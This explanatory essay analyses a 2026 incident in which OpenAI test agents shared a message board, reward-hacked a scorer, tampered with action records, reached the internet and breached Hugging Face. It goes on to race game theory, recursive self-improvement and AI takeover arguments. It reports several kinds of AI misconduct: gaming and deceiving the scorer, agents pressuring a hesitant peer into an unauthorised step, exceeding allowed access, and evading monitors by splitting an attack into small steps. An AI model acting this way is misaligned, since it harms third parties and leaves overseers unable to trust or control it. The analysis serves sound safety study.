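In the earlier cases, technology amplified a trait of a person or an institution, such as the Post Office's suspicion of subpostmasters. The Hugging Face breach is harder to explain this way because nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted anything like it.

Perhaps the agents had absorbed human habits from the writing in their training data. On the message board, they called one another peers, split into teams, set up mailboxes and apologised for false alarms. Some also took risks for the group. Certain experiments on the scorer could end an agent's run and ruin its result, and other agents recruited volunteers for them. When one volunteer hesitated, another agent urged it to honour its commitment because the information would help hundreds of others. The volunteer reasoned that fairness favoured going ahead, but METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

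The agents often gave up less in these sacrifices than it might seem. Recruiters looked for agents that had little computing budget left, and many volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag in the wrong way. The agents' human language is also weak evidence of human motives, because a model trained on human writing would probably describe any cooperation in human terms. In one respect the agents were not much like people, since METR noticed no free-riding, which is common when people share work that benefits everyone.

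OpenAI's evidence points more towards the rewards in reinforcement learning. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI recalls a program from about a decade ago that learned to collect the same targets over and over in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. That program had not learned from human writing, so a system can develop a drive to maximise a score without copying it from people.

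OpenAI found that during one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the systems around them, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. OpenAI thinks the communication began because the company had trained its models to work together on some tasks, and they carried the habit over to tasks they should have done alone. This could explain much of the agents' helpfulness on the message board without assuming that they were imitating human loyalty.

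Training for scores also explains why the agents mainly tried to deceive the automated scorer. At least a fifth of them showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and in every case METR saw, the purpose was to fool the scorer. METR found only rare, weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people. A human intruder would probably have worried more about Hugging Face's security staff than about a scorer.

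However, a behaviour that increases during training may have several causes. The most direct test of OpenAI's explanation would be a comparison with a similar model that had never practised teamwork, but OpenAI's account does not include one. METR could not run such a test because OpenAI had locked away the research model and excluded the origins of the behaviour from the investigation.

A third view puts the responsibility on the people who designed and ran the test. They used a score as a proxy for skill, included tasks that might have no solution, and gave agents little reason to stop and report a broken task. They also left out protections that OpenAI already had. In later tests, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security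 team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also concludes that the company's product guardrails would have identified the incident as unsafe.

There were also warnings before the breach. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet. On 4 July, heavy agent activity took down the internal system the agents shared. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and OpenAI approved new tests on 7 July. The leaders who responded to the outage did not know about the board or what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

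These mistakes explain why nobody stopped the agents, but not why the agents behaved as they did. Earlier OpenAI models had failed the same 198 tasks, but none is known to have broken into another company. Those models may have lacked the skill, the persistence or the habit of working together, all of which come from how a model is built and trained.

Similar incidents at other companies suggest that the breach had causes beyond OpenAI's own errors that summer. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic had disclosed similar cases of agents escaping test environments to cheat on tasks. In May 2026, two months before the breach, METR had also published a report documenting dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Other companies' agents had improvised message boards too. This evidence does little to show whether the behavior came from training on human writing or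 from training for scores, because the leading companies use both.

On the available evidence, training for high scores best explains the agents' conduct, and OpenAI's decisions best explain why that conduct went so far. Human writing probably shaped how the agents organised themselves and argued with one another, but it is unclear whether it gave them any of their aims.

That fits poorly with the claim that technology amplifies traits people already have. There is some earlier evidence of one institutional trait, OpenAI's reliance on scores. The company had trusted numbers over its testers' doubts when it launched the sycophantic update. The agents' test also relied on a number, but in 2026 the warnings apparently did not reach the right people, whereas in the earlier case OpenAI heard the warnings and overruled them. Two such different episodes are weak evidence of a lasting habit. OpenAI's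 reliance on scores also differs from the agents' pursuit of them, which seems to have come from the training itself, much as some trading algorithms learned to collude because of a flaw in how they learned.

The argument fits this case if a model's tendencies count as traits. By late May, weeks before the attack, agents were already cheating and leaving messages for one another. The July message board then amplified the effect of both tendencies by letting every agent use what any other had found. Calling these tendencies traits doesn't imply that the models are conscious, since researchers can measure how often a model cheats or flatters. But it does mean giving up the claim that the amplified traits are always human. In this case, one piece of technology amplified a flaw in another, which people had created without meaning to.

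### Why a group can fail when one agent would not

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) divides the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals end up with a result worse than one they could all have accepted, as when fleets overfish a sea. In collusion, agents cooperate where people do not want them to, for example by keeping prices high.

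Their driving experiment shows how agents that each behave correctly can still fail to coordinate. The researchers trained one model on American rules, under which drivers move right to let an ambulance pass, and another on Indian rules, which they described as requiring drivers to move left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two for a pair without this training. Testing either model among drivers who followed its own rules would not have revealed the problem.

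The Hugging Face breach is closest to collusion, although Hammond and colleagues define the term for competitive settings such as markets. OpenAI's agents were taking separate tests, not competing, and the results were meaningful only if each agent worked alone.

Miscoordination was common too. Agents overwrote one another's work, drew false conclusions about why their systems kept restarting, and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Some of these clashes could equally count as conflict, depending on whether an agent was pursuing its own task or the group's project. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems improve, but think conflict and collusion could get worse. If they are right, companies can't count on miscoordination to hamper agents as it did in July.

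The main advantage of the group was that a discovery had to happen only once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack needs three separate discoveries and that each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making any one of them. A lone agent makes all three with a probability of

0.001³, or one in a billion.

Even among 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that any of them makes all three is only about one in a million. If the agents share what they find, each discovery needs just one success among 1,200 attempts, which has a probability of

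1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70 per cent.

The group then makes all three discoveries with a probability of 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. A company that tested agents one at a time would estimate the danger at one in a billion, which is too low by a factor of hundreds of millions. The group's real advantage would be smaller, because copies of the same model tend to try the same things and fail in the same ways.

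Sharing also let agents learn things about the scorer that a lone agent could not. An agent stops running after it submits its answer, so it cannot see how the scorer responds. Agents that were about to finish used the message board to arrange for information about the scorer to reach those still running. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

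Refusals are much less effective in a group than when an agent works alone. If one of several hundred agents declines to attack a company, the others can continue and may also persuade those who hesitate. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it considered its next step unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission. Success also drew in more agents. On the morning of 11 July, after one agent had shown that the attack could work, participation among those on the board rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. This was a feedback loop, since every new participant could make discoveries that attracted others.

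The breach was therefore partly an emergent failure, because no test of a lone agent could have revealed what 700 of them would do together. But single agents had already reached the internet without permission in May, and many agents wrote openly in July that they were acting outside their task. Someone who had read a few of the right records could have predicted serious trouble without understanding how the agents would behave as a group.

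### Who had foreseen it

Researchers had known about reward hacking for at least a decade, and anyone familiar with it could have guessed that agents given impossible tasks would try to cheat. But that guess would not have included the agents finding one another, or some of them giving up their own results to help the rest.

Hammond and colleagues came much closer, about 17 months before the breach. They warned that groups of agents could combine or collude to develop dangerous abilities or goals that no individual agent has, and they listed attacks by swarms of agents among the security threats. They also complained that companies developed and tested AI systems in isolation, and they called for testing groups of agents for dangerous abilities. They anticipated coordination among agents, but not that models that had learned teamwork on some tasks would start using it during a test that was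 supposed to keep them apart.

OpenAI had less excuse than outsiders, because by late May some of its staff had seen agents communicate without permission and reach the internet. The people who approved the July tests apparently did not know all of this. Some people foresaw the failure in outline, and others could have prevented it with what was known at the time.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. The company is also training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them. Chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the July attack, because the agents made little effort to hide their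 reasoning from people. It would be less reliable against a group that split an attack into steps so small that each agent's part looked harmless.

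## The race between AI companies

The Hugging Face breach came out of tests by OpenAI, which was competing with several other companies to build the most capable AI. A company that wants to be first has a reason to cut back on safety work. If it also thinks its rivals are reckless, it has a second reason, because it may believe the world is safer if it wins. The ambition to be first is much older than today's AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that economists were modelling patent races by 1979. Combined with the fear that a reckless rival will win, this ambition could make every company less cautious, even if all of them would rather be careful.

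### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed how this can happen. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, or its skill at building AI. Each team's c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
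- e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so a team with skill c and precautions s scores c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Nobody in the model wants a disaster, but only the winner's precautions have any effect. When the maximum skill µ is large, skill matters more relative to risk-taking, so the most skilled team usually wins and teams gain little by cutting precautions.

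Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1.5, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, nothing goes wrong and each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 56.4 per cent and its expected payoff becomes 0.564 × 0.9, or about 0.508. That gain is small, but the careful team's expected payoff falls to 0.436, which gives it a reason to lower its own safety.

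The cuts continue until another one no longer pays. Suppose every team has the same safety level s, and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The expected loss is therefore ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

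se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en),

with an upper limit of 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the example, s = 1.5/(1 × 2) = 0.75. The chance of a disaster is 25 per cent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.375. Both teams would be better off with complete safety, but neither can achieve it alone.

### Why more teams and more knowledge can raise the danger

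Adding teams to the race makes each team less careful. Cutting safety by a small amount ε still raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, but a team with many rivals seldom wins, so its own cuts seldom cause a disaster. In the example, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the equilibrium level of safety from 0.75 to 0.3.

Armstrong and colleagues also compared teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas for µ = 1.5.

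| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B a capability of 0.9. To win, B must set its safety more than 0.3 below A's. At e = 1, B gets nothing from A's success, so if A chooses a safety level above 0.3, B will undercut it. A therefore stays at 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent.

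At e = 0.5, A can raise its safety to 0.6. B would then have to cut its own safety below 0.3 to win. Because B values A's success half as much as its own, a 30 per cent chance of its own success is worth no more to it than a 60 per cent chance of A's. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a limit of 1. With two teams, µ = 1.5 and e = 1, the lead is large enough for complete safety only one time in nine.

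Both results have exceptions. At low enmity, knowing everyone's capability can be slightly safer than knowing only one's own, as the table shows. More teams can also reduce the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With µ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent.

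### What the model assumes

The model assumes that there is one decisive prize, that each team chooses its level of safety once, and that teams cannot make agreements or check on one another. Safety always slows a team down and never wins it anything. All teams dislike one another equally, and no government intervenes. Real companies release one model after another, watch what their rivals do, and depend on customers and employees who may care about safety.

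Some conclusions change when a model lets companies adjust their speed over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that continuously choose a speed between a complete pause and the maximum. The danger depends on how far the more advanced AI has outpaced safety research. A joint slowdown is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster, the danger is greater or the companies are more patient. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and slowing down can be equilibria.

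Knowledge of rivals may also help in a repeated contest, because it lets each company see whether the other is keeping its side of a bargain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes Fudenberg and Koh's model of such a contest, in which hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. This is consistent with the earlier result, which applies to a single race, where a team that knows its rival's position knows how much safety it must give up to win.

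### Signs of competitive pressure

In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 beat GPT-5.1 on important tests. OpenAI then released GPT-5.2 two to three weeks early, according to Tech Trenches' *When Announcements Replace Innovation*, a blog post that draws on press reports. This is fairly good evidence of haste, but it does not show that OpenAI skipped any safety tests.

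Anthropic, which makes Claude, has behaved more as the model predicts. In February 2026 it removed its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. A company that keeps such a pledge while its rivals carry on may let them take the lead. By June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic was offering to slow down only if every rival did the same.

In an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. According to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 people signed the letter. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

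### Pauses, promises and an accord

Other events fit the model less well. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run without waiting for its rivals to do the same. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted this with Meta, which was speeding up. OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that autumn.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development (Amodei, 2026). He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the July breach, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

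Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that letting others watch is not the same as slowing down, and that an agreement between companies would need an exemption from American competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back.

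According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with the call to slow down. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from the same month, recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. None of this obliged anyone to slow down, and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still launching products in early October.

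Anthropic then slowed down on its own, delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and called it substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The essay also sets out five principles for legislation, including limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

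UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued and will make up for part of the delay. A few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI may become.

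Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company also released two new models on 9 November. But the delay was probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

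The cost of the delay is harder to estimate. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. But index funds had to buy the shares that day because the company was joining a major index, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

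### Why a company might slow down alone

One explanation is that safety sometimes helps a company compete. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A small change to the 2013 model shows how much this could matter. Suppose better recruits and more loyal customers make up for a fifth of the speed that safety costs. The score becomes c − 0.8s, and the equilibrium becomes

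s = µ/(0.8en).

In the example with two teams, this raises safety from 0.75 to about 0.94 and lowers the risk from 25 to about 6 per cent. If safety recovered only a fiftieth of its cost, the risk would still be about 23 per cent. Nobody has measured the real fraction, and Amodei has an interest in believing it is large because he is describing his own company's strategy.

Another explanation is that the Hugging Face breach raised the companies' estimate of the danger. This fits *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which greater danger makes a slowdown easier to sustain. If this explanation is right, the restraint may weaken as memories of the breach fade. The pauses lasted weeks and most products still came out, so the companies may also have held back only where they had little to lose.

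In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects to Anthropic racing to build superhuman AI in order to lead a race to the top. The post argues that this pushes rivals to race too, and that Anthropic could set the same example from second place. Dario Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he says the example is more powerful when the leading company sets it, and he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how fast and how carefully the other companies would have worked without Anthropic.

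The same problem limits any test of the 2013 model. Companies have been more cautious at some times than at others, but there is no comparable AI company without rivals. Armstrong and colleagues had described the danger thirteen years earlier, so it was no surprise.

### AI that speeds up its own development

In the 2013 model, each team's capability is fixed. By 2026, companies were using their AI to help build its successors, so a company with better AI could improve it faster and extend its lead. By Anthropic's index, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

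The index also does not measure speed. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 74 per cent as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The actual speed-up could be smaller if Claude led mostly minor tasks, or larger if it also helped people with the rest.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers rather than working alone.

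This was still an estimate from one company's results on tasks that are easy to check. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, but METR considered their answers very weak evidence. Making one person more productive also may not speed up a company if a shortage of computers is delaying its experiments.

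Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that removing it made METR's work harder to check. His concern is reasonable, because a rival could copy Anthropic's methods, but a slowdown that depends on trust needs evidence that others can examine.

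*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the feedback loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In the paper's basic model, better algorithms change how hard it is to find further improvements. They also make AI more capable, which helps researchers find them.

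Suppose, with invented numbers, that algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. This directly raises the rate of further improvement by 0.6 per cent. It also makes the AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of capability raises the rate of improvement by another 0.6 per cent. The total effect is

0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 per cent.

Because this total is less than 1 per cent, improvements do not keep up with the growing stock of technology, and percentage growth gradually slows. If AI became useful enough in research to raise the last figure from 0.6 to 1, the total would be 1.1 per cent and growth would accelerate without extra people or computers.

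Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop would sustain itself if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of AI ability, made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent per point. Over a ten-point rise, a 15 per cent gain per point would make research about four times as productive, while a 9 per cent gain would make it about 2.4 times as productive.

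The estimate relies partly on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which may be exaggerated. It also averages over a period in which the effect was growing, so the latest value could be higher. METR's later finding does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the company's computing power was still growing. METR was confident that faster growth in computing had not caused the acceleration, but progress can double in speed without being able to sustain the acceleration by itself. Shortages of data, computing power or human judgement could also weaken the loop as AI improves.

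A stronger loop can help the leader pull far ahead, which in the 2013 model lets it be more careful. But companies that expect a small early lead to grow have more reason to fight for it. Delays also set them back further, since at double the old speed, a six-week pause gives up as much progress as a twelve-week pause used to.

Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at every leading company. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the longer wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic's rule exempts safety research, and the company decides what counts as safety research. A wait required by law would be easier to enforce if outside evaluators made that decision.

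### Whether "race" is the right word

International Business Times Australia pointed out that none of the leading AI companies had defined what winning the race would mean. One company can have the best test scores while another has more customers. Calling the contest a race may therefore make it seem more decisive than it is, because a race has a finishing line and usually one winner. The word can also lead companies to act as if they were in a race, since a company that expects its rivals to cut corners may do so first.

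A game used in recent experiments shows when this can happen. In each round, as *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, two companies each choose between a safe option, which moves the company forward 1 step, and an unsafe one, which moves it 1.5 steps but raises its own risk of losing everything. The company that gets furthest wins a prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates the expected payoffs if each company sticks to one option throughout. Here p is the risk that a company that always chooses the unsafe option loses everything.

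| A company's choice | Payoff if its rival is always safe | Payoff if its rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

If p is 0.7, a company with a safe rival earns 59 by being safe and about 36 by being unsafe. With an unsafe rival, it earns only 5.4 by being safe and about 20 by being unsafe. Each company's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and if both expect a race, both will choose to be unsafe. This is true for any p between about 0.52 and 0.92.

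Below 0.52, the unsafe option has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so calling the contest something else would not help. These thresholds come from the game's invented payoffs and do not apply to real companies. The game also makes each company bear its own risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone, which would weaken a company's incentive to be careful.

Talk of dangerous rivals can have a similar effect by raising enmity. In the 2013 example with two teams, where neither knows its own or the other's capability, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk of disaster from zero to 25 per cent. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If he is right about the consequences, his enmity reflects a real danger, and better language will not remove it. American companies could still lower the enmity among themselves.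 *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the 2013 model to study one way to do this: sharing the winner's profits so that losing is less bad.

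## Arguments that amplified harms could combine into a catastrophe

The earlier failures all had limits. Share prices soon recovered from the Flash Crash, and British journalists, courts and politicians eventually exposed the Horizon scandal. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that harms from AI could weaken such safeguards and combine into a catastrophe from which nobody could recover.

One version of this argument concerns a polycrisis, a set of harms that worsen one another and so do more damage together than the sum of each alone. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) asks whether AI could cause one severe enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through an outcome such as extinction, a permanent dictatorship or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. He argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and compares his method to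 that of NASA engineers, who study how a mission could fail without claiming that it will.

### Three assumptions about the world

Bales assumes that power will stay divided among many people, companies and governments, so that no single actor can ignore the united opposition of the rest. He also assumes that change will speed up but that people will still be able to keep up, at least with the help of AI tools and more flexible institutions. In his scenario, AI agents will become common, but none will have unlimited ambitions like those of the imaginary AI that conquers the world to make paperclips. Meanwhile, AI will become more capable and spread through the economy, the armed forces and scientific research.

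These assumptions exclude the best-known stories of AI catastrophe, in which one system suddenly becomes powerful enough to take over. Someone who finds those stories far-fetched can still accept Bales's starting point. He finished the paper in February 2025, and some of his assumptions now look less plausible. By 2026 AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company because of a test score, a small example of the extreme strategies he assumed would not occur. Bales thinks the assumptions matter even if they hold only briefly, because getting through that period well could still be important.

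### From separate harms to a combined one

The argument itself consists of three claims:

- HARMS: AI will cause several kinds of harm that are worth considering separately.
- INTERACTION: together, these harms will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
- CATASTROPHE: the combined harm will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

HARMS has the best support. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages or unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. He cites the WannaCry attack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million without the use of AI. He described language models' hacking abilities as rudimentary, a judgement that was out of date 17 months later, after the Hugging Face breach. But he accepts that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on elections so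 far, and that automation may create enough new work to replace the jobs it removes.

To support INTERACTION, Bales gives a few examples of one harm contributing to another. A cyberattack might release knowledge about making weapons, and people who feel left behind by rising inequality might be more likely to believe disinformation. His main argument is more general: some harms reduce a society's response capacity, its ability to notice a problem, agree on it and act, and this makes every other harm harder to deal with. He describes four ways harms could reduce this capacity.

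The first is a broken social contract. Bales draws on Peter Turchin and on Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that rising inequality drives more people to compete for places in the elite. Those who fail may try to overthrow the elite, with support from a resentful public, and the conflict leaves the government less able to act. This sweeping theory of history is hard to test, but it only requires AI to raise unemployment and inequality.

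Institutions can also become exhausted. At the peak of the Covid pandemic, Britain's health system had little capacity left for anything else. A series of disasters can wear people down until they stop believing that a response will help. However, one harm weakens the response to another only if both responses need the same people, money or political attention. A pandemic uses up nurses and hospital beds, while a cyberattack uses up security engineers.

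A third problem is that wealth insulates the people with the most power to act. A failure that closes a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one, so the rich may not notice the harm or feel much need to stop it. This argument is weaker for harms such as an engineered disease or a long failure of the power grid, because private hospitals and gated communities offer little protection against them.

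Finally, disinformation and rapid change could degrade public knowledge until people no longer agree on what is happening. There is little direct evidence for this. The experiments on ranked feeds mostly measured political attitudes and hostility, and several found small effects or none.

### An illustration with three harms

Bales gives no figures, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose AI causes three harms, each of size 10 on its own. Each one removes 20 per cent of the capacity available against each of the others, and a harm grows in inverse proportion to the capacity that remains. Every harm has two others alongside it, so society has 60 per cent of its normal capacity to deal with it, and its size becomes

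10/0.6 = 16.7.

The three harms total 50, compared with 30 if they had not interacted.

This calculation adds the two losses of capacity together. If the second harm instead removes 20 per cent of the capacity left after the first, 64 per cent remains and the total is about 47. The choice of method makes little difference with three harms but a great deal with five or six.

| Number of harms | Total without interaction | Total if losses add up | Total if each loss is a share of what is left |
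|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 50 | 47 |
| 4 | 40 | 100 | 78 |
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 122 |
| 6 | 60 | no limit | 183 |

The table leaves out feedback. In it, a harm that has grown from 10 to 16.7 removes no more capacity than before. Bales worries about loops in which harms keep strengthening one another. Suppose each harm removes capacity in proportion to its size, and the losses add up. Two harms then settle at a total of about 28. With three, each harm grows from 10 to 16.7 and then to 30, at which point the other two have used up all the capacity for dealing with it. As with the hasty editors and suspicious readers, a small change in the links can determine whether the problem stays bounded.

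### Three ways it could end

One end state is an extreme concentration of power. A few people, companies or countries get most of the benefits of AI and protect their position with surveillance and autonomous weapons, while everyone else is too divided to stop them. This seems to contradict INTERACTION, which relies on governments becoming weaker. Bales replies that AI could weaken some states and strengthen others, or weaken a state first and then help an authoritarian government that takes it over. The hardest claim to establish is that this concentration of power would be permanent. Dictatorships have ended in revolts, military defeats and quarrels over the succession. Autonomous weapons might prevent a revolt, but they would not obviously settle a dispute over the succession.

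In the second end state, people gradually hand over so many decisions to AI systems that nobody is in control. Those who refuse to delegate lose out to competitors, and the systems end up promoting the interests of narrow groups or pursuing proxy measures such as GDP instead of human well-being. People already base many decisions on proxies, but more capable systems would pursue them on a larger scale. Taking back control would be hard because the people with power might be benefiting, others might have lost the necessary skills, and any group that stopped using AI would fall behind.

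The last is a takeover by power-seeking AI systems. Bales thinks a healthy society might well defeat such an attempt, but that a polycrisis would make a takeover easier. AI systems might already hold much of the power, and a society that had lost its capacity to respond would be slower to recognise the danger and organise a defence. A less capable AI could therefore succeed, and one with only a moderate desire for power might try because the attempt would be less risky.

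Bales assigns no probabilities to his claims. In an invented example, someone gives HARMS a 90 per cent chance, INTERACTION a 50 per cent chance if HARMS is true, and CATASTROPHE a 10 per cent chance if both are true, which makes 4.5 per cent overall. Someone else who agrees about the first two but gives CATASTROPHE only a 1 per cent chance arrives at 0.45 per cent. The disagreement is mostly about the last claim, which has the least evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step from a local failure to an existential outcome needs its own support. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption does not show that people could never recover, since they live in many different places and some would probably adapt.

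### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path to the second end state that requires no disaster. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these institutions depend on people, and so have a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. States need citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has encouraged rulers to provide schools and extend political rights.

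If AI replaced most human labour, both forms of influence would weaken. A strike would achieve little, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them become richer still. Kulveit and colleagues add that some institutional incentives already harm people, and that AI may pursue those incentives more effectively than people do.

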